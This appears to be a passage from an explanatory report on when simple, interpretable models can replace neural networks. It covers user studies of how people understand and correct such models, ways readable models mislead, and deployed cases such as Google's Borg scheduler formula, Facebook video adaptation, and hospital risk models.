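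Billa and colleagues found that exact searches for sparse trees can take far longer than standard training. If a search takes 1,000 seconds and the resulting tree saves one millisecond per prediction, the tree must make a million predictions to offset the search time. According to *SymbolNet* (2024), searches like PySR's typically get slower and less accurate beyond about ten inputs.

For a table that a team uses only once, a foundation model may be cheaper overall than boosted trees. Chistyakov and colleagues used cloud prices to convert processor time into equivalent hours on an A100 graphics processor. Tuning boosted trees took a median of 0.04 hours per data set, while the foundation model TabICLv2 took 0.007 hours to process the table and make all its predictions. But the mean was higher for TabICLv2, at 0.48 hours compared with 0.1 for boosted trees, because it took so long on a few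 very large tables. These figures leave out the roughly 1,180 hours that TabICLv2's developers spent on pretraining.

Whether speed matters often depends on the number of predictions. In the heart-attack survey, TabICL took about 13 ms per person, which a doctor seeing one patient at a time would not notice. At that rate, an insurer would need about 3.6 hours to score a million customers, while the EBM would finish in about a second. Even that difference may not justify replacing TabICL if the insurer runs the job overnight once a month.

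## Testing whether people can understand and correct the model

People can misread even a short model, so an organisation that replaces a network to let its staff follow the decisions needs to test whether they can. In user studies, people are better at working out what a model will predict when it is short and visible, but this hasn't led them to make better use of its predictions. In several experiments, seeing the model made people worse at catching its mistakes.

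### Tasks that test understanding

The most common test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given case. With the breast-lesion scorecard, a radiologist would read a patient's details and state the risk the scorecard would assign. The tester has to hide the model's answer, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did in 20 test trials per participant. The test should also prevent people from guessing the answer from general knowledge. For example, a teacher can guess that a model will flag a pupil who has failed before, without understanding the model. The 2026 study avoided this by choosing a task on which participants had no such knowledge.

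In a counterfactual task, people identify what change to the input would alter the output. On the scorecard, the 65-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion has a risk of 13.8%. The only single change that would bring this below 10% is lowering the age to under 60, which removes three points and reduces the risk to 6.0%.

To test whether reviewers can find errors, a team can plant one, for instance by giving a spiky margin −2 points instead of 2. Some reviewers should get an unaltered scorecard so the team can also count false alarms. Harmanpreet Kaur and others (2020) planted faults in census data and gave data scientists an additive model trained on it. One fault assigned an age of 38 to some high earners, which distorted the model's age curve at 38. According to the 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Kaur's team found that data scientists over-trusted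 and misused interpretability tools.

Editing is the most demanding task, because the person has to correct one part of the model without damaging the rest. Zijie Wang and others (2022) built GAM Changer, a program for reshaping an additive model's curves by hand. Seven data scientists found it easy to use, but that doesn't show that their edits were right. In the heart-attack study, deleting every term that involved sex left a third of the gap between women and men, so a team has to test an edited model on new cases.

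### The apartment-price experiments

The most thorough evidence comes from four experiments with 3,800 people by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018). Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights and half could not. The team made both models give the same rounded predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups, so only the presentation differed.

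In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A control group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions much more accurately than the other groups did (p < 0.001).

Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model (p = 0.5). Following the predictions would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but this difference did not appear in the second experiment.

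The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it far too highly because each extra bathroom added $350,000 regardless of the apartment's size. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not (p = 0.003).

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the large mistake? |
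|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People who could simulate the model well may also have stuck to their own high guess of its prediction. Those guesses can't be the whole explanation, because the harm still appeared in the fourth experiment, where nobody made one. The warning was one sentence about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The warning helped people with either presentation.

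Showing people too much detail also seemed to hurt their performance on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating prices, although the team made this comparison only after seeing the data.

These experiments compare showing a formula with hiding it, rather than a simple model with a network. The hidden model was also a linear regression, and people could partly learn its regular behaviour from ten examples. The participants were members of the public rather than estate agents. An organisation with a readable model can hide the weights until someone asks for them, as the team suggests, and can have staff record their own estimate first.

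Being able to read the model helped the team itself, which designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing the large weight on bathrooms. A specialist who reads a model before deployment may therefore find a weakness that an ordinary user would miss when looking at the same weights during a decision.

### Trees and weights in a 2026 study

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two kinds of interpretable model. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six measurements, then approximated each network with a linear model and a decision tree of depth two or three. The 340 participants saw the tree, the linear model's weights or a random mixture of the two. In 40 trials they tried to predict the network's answer, and in another 40 they tried to change its answer by altering one measurement. The classes were labelled "Type 1" and "Type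 2", so participants could not use prior knowledge of which mushrooms are poisonous.

| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer, mushrooms, model visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer, wine, model hidden after practice | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the prediction tasks. Trees were easy to follow on the screen but hard to remember. On the wine task, people given a tree scored 74.8% when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't, while people given weights did about as well either way. A nurse who works from memory may therefore do better with a few points per feature than with a tree, at least when the effects are roughly additive. On the mushroom task, where the effects weren't roughly additive, the visible tree was clearly better.

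Participants scored low on changing the answer partly because they were working with stand-ins for the network. A participant could move a wine just past a threshold in the tree and still fail, because the network's threshold was elsewhere. If the tree had been making the decisions, the same change would have worked. The scores may also overstate how well the general public would do, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test.

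### Teachers and property workers

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, ran two surveys of people who worked in the fields concerned. They asked 168 people in school education about models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 people in property about models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or linear regression) and one random forest, which was shown either alone or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. Everyone also saw a ranking of the features by overall importance.

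For each model, participants predicted the output for one case and named the most important feature. Interpretable models had no significant advantage on either task, and people rated them as more confusing. Participants predicted the output best using the forest without SHAP in education and the forest with SHAP in housing. They were worst at naming the most important feature when using the tree, because they tended to pick the question at the top or one at the bottom. The top question applies to every case, but a feature that appears in several lower branches can have a larger effect on the output.

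Accuracy did not show a simple trade-off either. The best complex model and the best interpretable one were about one percentage point apart in both education and housing. A school may have tutors for only a quarter of its pupils, so Bell and colleagues also measured what share of the top-scoring quarter were true positives. The best models of both kinds tied at 77% in education, but in housing the best complex model, XGBoost, scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%. The forest that participants judged scored 78%, the same as the tree.

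These results are evidence against assuming that people will understand a model because it belongs to an interpretable class, but they are weaker evidence that people understand a random forest equally well. Each person answered only one question of each kind per model, so the surveys could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Teachers could also predict a sensible model's output from experience and the feature ranking. Neither task required them to find a mistake or work out exactly why a pupil was flagged, the tasks where a readable rule should help most. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the feature question confused some people, who named the feature that mattered most for the pupil or house they were shown.

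### How much accuracy people would give up

In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) tested which models people want to use, which is different from whether they understand them. They asked 154 people to choose between a readable rule and a more opaque model, and showed them the estimated accuracy of each. Ten people failed the attention checks, and the remaining 144 each answered 12 questions about income, credit or re-arrest.

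About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it lost up to 4% of the other model's accuracy. If that model were right 85% of the time, a 4% loss would lower the figure to 81.6%. At a 5% loss, acceptance dropped by roughly another 20 percentage points. At least 30% still chose the rule at a 25% loss, which would lower accuracy from 85% to about 64%.

Most participants were students of computer science or business, and nothing happened to them if a prediction was wrong. A loan applicant or a patient might choose differently. The survey results therefore can't be used to set the acceptable margin for a real replacement, but they suggest that users of the same system will disagree about it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the user should be able to choose for each case. Letting the user choose suits advice better than decisions about loans or prison sentences, because two people with identical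 records could get different outcomes depending on who handled the case.

### How readable models mislead

Suppose a lender records how many late payments two credit agencies, A and B, report for each applicant, and the agencies agree about almost everyone. The data then can't show which count matters. Each of these four models adds its contribution to a constant of −2 and converts the total into a risk:

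| Contribution | Risk if both report two late payments | Risk if A reports two and B reports one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × A | 31% | 31% |
| 0.6 × B | 31% | 20% |
| 0.3 × A + 0.3 × B | 31% | 25% |
| 1.0 × A − 0.4 × B | 31% | 40% |

All four are equally accurate as long as the agencies agree. A reader of the first would conclude that agency B's report is irrelevant, while a reader of the last would conclude that late payments reported by B lower a person's risk. If B later starts updating its records more slowly, the models will start to give different risks. The eight-feature apartment model similarly gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this put some people off.

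Curves have the same problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three features, one of them computed from another feature plus a little noise. When they replaced the computed feature with the one it came from, the typical error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the new model showed a curve for a feature with no direct effect. Some training methods penalize overlap between curves, but if two features are identical, they arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. Zhang and colleagues consider a single stable model adequate for automating decisions but risky as a guide to how the world works.

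A reader can mistake a feature's weight for a causal effect even when the feature overlaps with nothing else in the table. If a scorecard deducts risk points for having five or more open accounts, an applicant with four could improve their score by opening another. That might not make them more likely to repay, because reliable people may just find it easier to open accounts. Readers could make the same mistake with the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk, and only evidence from outside the model can correct it.

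Equally accurate trees can also suggest different explanations. One re-arrest tree might begin with age and another with prior offences, and a reader of either could mistake that first feature for the main reason people reoffend. Since the COMPAS data allow so many near-optimal trees, looking for features that nearly all of them depend on is safer. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines which of several equally accurate additive models with different-looking curves best suits a particular user.

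A model's size can also make its errors hard to find. People could score well on forward simulation with a full tree of 512 leaves, since each case takes only nine questions, but an auditor who spent half a minute on each leaf would need more than four hours to check them all for a planted error. Isaac Lage and others found that people simulated sets of rules less well as the rules grew longer and introduced more new concepts. A team should therefore test the task its users will perform, on the full model rather than a simplified drawing of it.

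### Checking a model that people misread

Someone who misreads a simple model can check their reading by calculation. If two reviewers disagree about how a third bathroom changes the apartment model's predicted price, they can look up the weight and see that it adds $350,000. A post-hoc explanation can't settle such a disagreement, because it may be wrong about the model it describes. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a network's outputs around a single case. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone can also manipulate the inputs to make such an explanation misleading. In the wine and mushroom study, even a perfect reader could have matched the network only 90% of the time, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases on which the displayed tree or weights agreed with the network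 that often.

A simple model can be checked exactly, but this helps only if someone does the checking. Participants in the apartment experiments could see the whole formula and still accepted an absurd price. Much of the checking can happen before deployment, when there is time for it. A scorecard with ten yes/no items has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can list every score and a specialist can review the strangest ones. The software can then warn users when a new case has a similarly unusual combination of features.

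## Cases in which a simple model was used in place of a neural network

Published examples of an organisation replacing a working neural network with a simple model are hard to find. The closest is a short program that slightly outperformed a network Google was using in its compiler software, though Google hasn't announced a switch. More often, a team trained or considered a network and then deployed something simpler. In many other projects, a simple model performed nearly as well as a network in tests but was not deployed.

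| Task | Simple model | Was the rival network in service? | Did the simple model go into service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs smaller | 143-line program | Yes | Not announced |
| Choosing video quality at Facebook | Weighted sum with three fitted numbers | No | Yes, in a week-long live test |
| Assigning jobs to Google's computers | One-line formula | No | Yes |
| Warning that a hospital patient is getting worse | Sum of straight-line pieces, then logistic regression | No | Yes |
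| Predicting deaths from pneumonia | Logistic regression | No | The project chose it over the network for planned use with patients |
| Controlling video quality and data-centre traffic | Decision trees | No | No |
| Estimating cloud cover in a climate model | Equation with 11 fitted numbers | No | Only in research simulations |

### A compiler rule that beat the network in use

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In doing so, it can replace a call to a function with a copy of the function's code, which is called inlining. Inlining usually makes the program longer, but it can make it shorter if the function has only one caller or if the compiler can simplify the copy. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, decides when to inline using a hand-written rule of 2,115 lines. *MLGO* (2021) describes software that uses a neural network for this decision instead,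 and Google later used such a network to shrink its programs.

In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule written in ordinary C++. The best rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the network. On four versions of one program from consecutive months, it reduced size by 5.75% to 5.95%, slightly more than the network did. The compiler checks separately whether each copy is allowed, so a bad rule can make a program larger but not incorrect.

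The comparison favours the new rule in two ways. Google had trained the network about two years earlier, on older code, and the network received only 38 prepared features, while the new rule could use any information in the compiler. When the team limited the search to those 38 features, the reduction was 4.27%, against 5.23% with full access, in both cases without separately tuning the rule's constants. A newly trained network might therefore beat the rule if both had the same inputs.

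An engineer can see why the rule works by reading it. It copies functions that have only one caller, because this removes both the call and the original function. It also favours functions that only read data, because the compiler can often delete much of their code after copying them. Chen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the rule's length, because the 2,115-line version also has to make programs fast.

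Speed was harder to improve. A search that started from scratch stalled at programs 2.4% slower than those built with the hand-written rule. A newer language model, also starting from scratch, had only matched that rule after about a week. The programs became faster, by 0.61%, only when the newer model continued from the older model's best attempt. The team didn't compare this version with a neural network.

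Google would mainly save engineering work, because a C++ rule doesn't need the special compiler support that a network does. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system "provided insights" for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller, which is probably the same result.

### Video streaming at Facebook

A video player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and has to choose a quality for each piece. If it aims too high for the connection, playback stalls. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to make this choice using more than 100,000 recorded sessions from Facebook's website. When they plotted the network's decisions, the boundaries between quality levels were almost straight lines. They therefore fitted a weighted sum to its output:

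$$\text{target} = a \times \text{predicted bandwidth} + b \times \text{video already downloaded} + c$$

The player picks the highest available quality below the target. The team gave up some of the network's performance because engineers could check this rule before sending it to users' browsers. In simulation, video stalled 0.8% more on average with the rule than with the network, and its quality was 0.6% lower. The loss was larger in the sessions that stalled most, with stalling 8.9% worse at the 95th percentile.

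The team then tested the rule live for a week on over 30 million viewing sessions. Compared with Facebook's existing hand-tuned method, it raised the average bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The live test didn't include the network, so the network's advantage over the weighted sum is known only from simulation.

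The network was still useful for training the simpler model, because a weighted sum trained directly by reinforcement learning did worse than Facebook's existing method. Mao and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has difficulty finding good settings for such a limited model, even where they exist. However, they consider a direct search for the best values more practical when a rule has only a few adjustable numbers. A team with the same three-number rule could therefore try that first and might not need a network. Mao and colleagues expected a network to be more useful with additional inputs, such as the viewer's region or the content of the video.

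### Google's job scheduler

AlphaEvolve also produced a formula for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. The formula tries to avoid this waste. For each machine that could run a job, let $c$ be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and let $m$ be the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

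$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours machines with higher scores. The last two terms are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so a machine scores well if the job would use up its processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 GB of free memory has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. Another with 4 free processors and 80 GB of free memory has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, and scores −5.8. Borg would rank the first machine higher. On the second, the job would leave 72 GB of memory free but only 2 processors to use it.

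Google said it chose this formula over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to debug and deploy. By May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the formula had been in production for more than a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. That figure is the improvement over Google's earlier scheduling rule. Google gave no figures for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much better the formula performed.

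The scheduler is the strongest example of long-term use among these cases, but its task suits a short formula unusually well. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already filtered for suitability, using two numbers per machine.

### Two hospital projects

#### Pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States chose logistic regression to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, even though neural networks were the most accurate models. The aim was for hospitals to admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, the best network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the network's AUROC was about 0.02 higher.

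According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers rejected the neural network because it might have learned dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. A rule-learning program had already exposed the misleading pattern about asthma, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it from the network, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as low-risk and recommended sending them home without anyone noticing the pattern. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

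Caruana and colleagues later returned to the second data set, which covers 14,199 patients, with an additive model of the kind that EBMs now use. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The old network had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, so the additive model nearly matched it. The model's curves also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana argues that the 1990s network had probably also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

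This supports the project's caution, although nobody examined the old network to confirm it. The case also shows a weakness of AUROC as a measure of the accuracy the project gave up. On the recorded data, a model scores higher if it gives asthma patients a low risk. Removing the asthma term would probably lower the AUROC but make the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

#### A warning system in Toronto

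St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto deployed a simpler model for practical reasons in CHARTwatch, a system that estimates the risk that a patient on the general medicine ward will die or need intensive care. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) report in *From compute to care* that the developers tried several methods, including additive models and neural networks, before choosing multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds a score from straight-line pieces. One piece might add nothing while a patient's breathing rate is below 22, then add a fixed amount for each extra breath per minute. A logistic regression combines the current score with recent changes in it.

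The developers chose MARS because it performed about as well as the more complex models, selected features automatically, captured interactions and needed little computation. They didn't list readability as a reason. MARS can multiply terms for different features together, so a large MARS model is harder to follow than a scorecard or a set of separate curves.

CHARTwatch's AUROC was 0.786 in a trial period when staff did not see the results, and 0.759 in the first 19 months of use. It sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. The developers had set the alert threshold so that 40% of flagged patients would deteriorate or need palliative care, but the actual share was 27%. During the trial period, they had to drop medications and nurses' notes from the inputs because the database connections were unreliable. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that this did not affect performance.

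Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that CHARTWatch, a warning system built on a fairly simple model, reduced this risk by 26%. The study compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes in care may have contributed. The hospital had also trained staff to respond to alerts, and a high-risk alert called for vital-sign checks every four hours. The result is good evidence that a hospital can benefit from such a system, but it doesn't show that a neural network sending similar alerts would have saved fewer lives.

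### Models that matched a network only in tests

#### Network traffic and video

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, converted two research neural networks, Pensieve and AuTO, into decision trees using Metis, a method based on VIPER. Pensieve chooses video quality, like Facebook's system, and AuTO schedules transfers between servers in a data centre. The tree made from Pensieve had an average quality score within 0.6% of the original's, and the tree made from AuTO performed within 2% of the original. These losses are small compared with the networks' gains over older methods, which were 14% for Pensieve and up to 48% for AuTO.

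The trees saved time in both systems. Pensieve runs in the viewer's browser, which must first download the network. On a typical connection in the tests, this added 9.36 seconds to the page's load time, while the tree added 0.06 seconds. AuTO's network needed 62 milliseconds per decision, and short transfers had finished by then. The tree was about 27 times faster and could therefore schedule 33% more transfers. Although the tree was slightly less accurate, its faster decisions let transfers on two workloads finish 1.5% and 4.4% sooner on average than with the original network.

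The conversion also helped the team fix a fault. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was the 2,850-kilobit version of the video, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4% of the time and kept switching between a lower and a higher quality. The team gave more weight to the rarely chosen qualities in the tree's training data, and the new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on one set of recorded connections.

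Metis is evidence that trees can replace this kind of network, but it does not show that the trees are easy to read. Meng and colleagues printed only the top four layers of the Pensieve tree, and running one of the AuTO trees on a network card took about 1,000 lines of code. They tested the AuTO trees on only 16 servers and the Pensieve tree on recorded connections, with no live users in either test.

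#### Buildings and computer clusters

Researchers have proposed similar conversions for heating and cooling. The method in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) first uses a building's records to learn a model of how its temperature responds. An optimizer uses this model to find good actions for many situations, and CART fits a decision tree to the results. The tree is mainly for safety, because an engineer can check every leaf against a rule such as "never switch off the heating when an occupied room is below 18 °C". Checking a neural network would require testing an enormous number of situations or using special verification software.

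*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) applies the same approach to scheduling jobs across computers. It describes a significant gap between reinforcement-learning schedulers and practical use, and proposes a decision tree partly because engineers can patch it when it handles an unusual case badly.

#### Clouds in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes much larger than most clouds, so they need a rule that uses average conditions in each box, such as humidity and temperature, to estimate how much of it is cloudy. To improve this rule in ICON, a German climate model, *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) compares traditional formulas, simple regressions, neural networks and equations found by symbolic regression.

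Arthur Grundner and others report in the version published in 2024 that their best equation explained 94% of the variation in cloud cover, comparable to the neural networks, with 11 fitted numbers. It also adapted better than the other models to a second data set, based on real observations. This matters for climate projections because a rule that fits today's weather also has to work in a warmer atmosphere. The group has since put the equation into ICON for research simulations and reported smaller errors in cloud cover. The equation saves little computation compared with ICON's existing rule, which is also a formula, so accuracy is the main reason to adopt it.

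#### Database indexes

A database index finds where a record is stored. If the database keeps its records in order, the index can be a function that predicts a record's position from its key, such as a customer number. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) used neural networks for this. Their indexes were up to 70% faster than a standard index, while using about a tenth of the memory.

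Straight lines soon proved good enough for much of the work. *LMG Index* (2025) notes that the bottom layer of a learned index, which makes the final prediction, often consists of linear pieces because they are simple and fit well. For keys between 10,000 and 20,000, one piece might be

$$\text{position} = 300 + 0.05 \times (\text{key} - 10{,}000)$$

If one piece of the model predicts that key 14,000 is near position 500, and is known never to be wrong by more than 8 places, the database searches positions 492 to 508 and will find the record if it exists. A less accurate model makes the search slightly longer but never causes a wrong answer, so replacing a network is much safer here than in medicine or lending.

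Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) found in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* that learned indexes could be faster than traditional ones on data that fits in memory and doesn't change. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) reports significantly faster reads after engineers added a learned index to Google's Bigtable database. But both comparisons were with traditional indexes rather than neural networks. Engineers also use linear pieces for speed, and nobody needs to read the thousands of pieces in a large index.

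### Legal reasons to choose a readable model

In consumer lending, scorecards often predate neural networks, and US law gives lenders a reason to keep them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit have a right to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A lender that uses a scorecard can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points. Explaining a neural network's decision requires a post-hoc method, and different methods may rank the reasons differently. The regulation doesn't prohibit complex models, though.

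The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output and oversee their operation. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, so replacing a network with a scorecard wouldn't necessarily remove the duties, though it would probably make them easier to meet.

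### Moves from simple rules to networks

Published cases are biased towards successes because a team that tests a scorecard and then keeps its network has little reason to write about it. The number of successful replacements therefore doesn't show how many teams tried and failed. Most of the results above also come from the people who built the simple models.

Some organisations have also replaced simpler models with neural networks. Google's compiler network had replaced a hand-written rule years before AlphaEvolve produced the shorter one. Airbnb first ranked search results with a hand-written scoring formula, then with gradient-boosted trees and finally with a neural network. Malay Haldar and others (2018) report that the first network launched brought in no more bookings than the boosted trees. Larger gains came only after the engineers simplified the inputs and trained a deeper network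 on far more data, so a test of the first network alone would have suggested that Airbnb had nothing to gain from switching.

The chess program Stockfish long judged positions with a hand-written formula that added up terms for pieces, pawn structure and king safety. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor, and the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one. They removed the hand-written formula in 2024. In chess, nobody needs a reason for each move, and there is no label noise because the rules and the position fully determine the result of perfect play. The formula's readability helped the developers who maintained it, but this did not make up for the large difference in playing strength.
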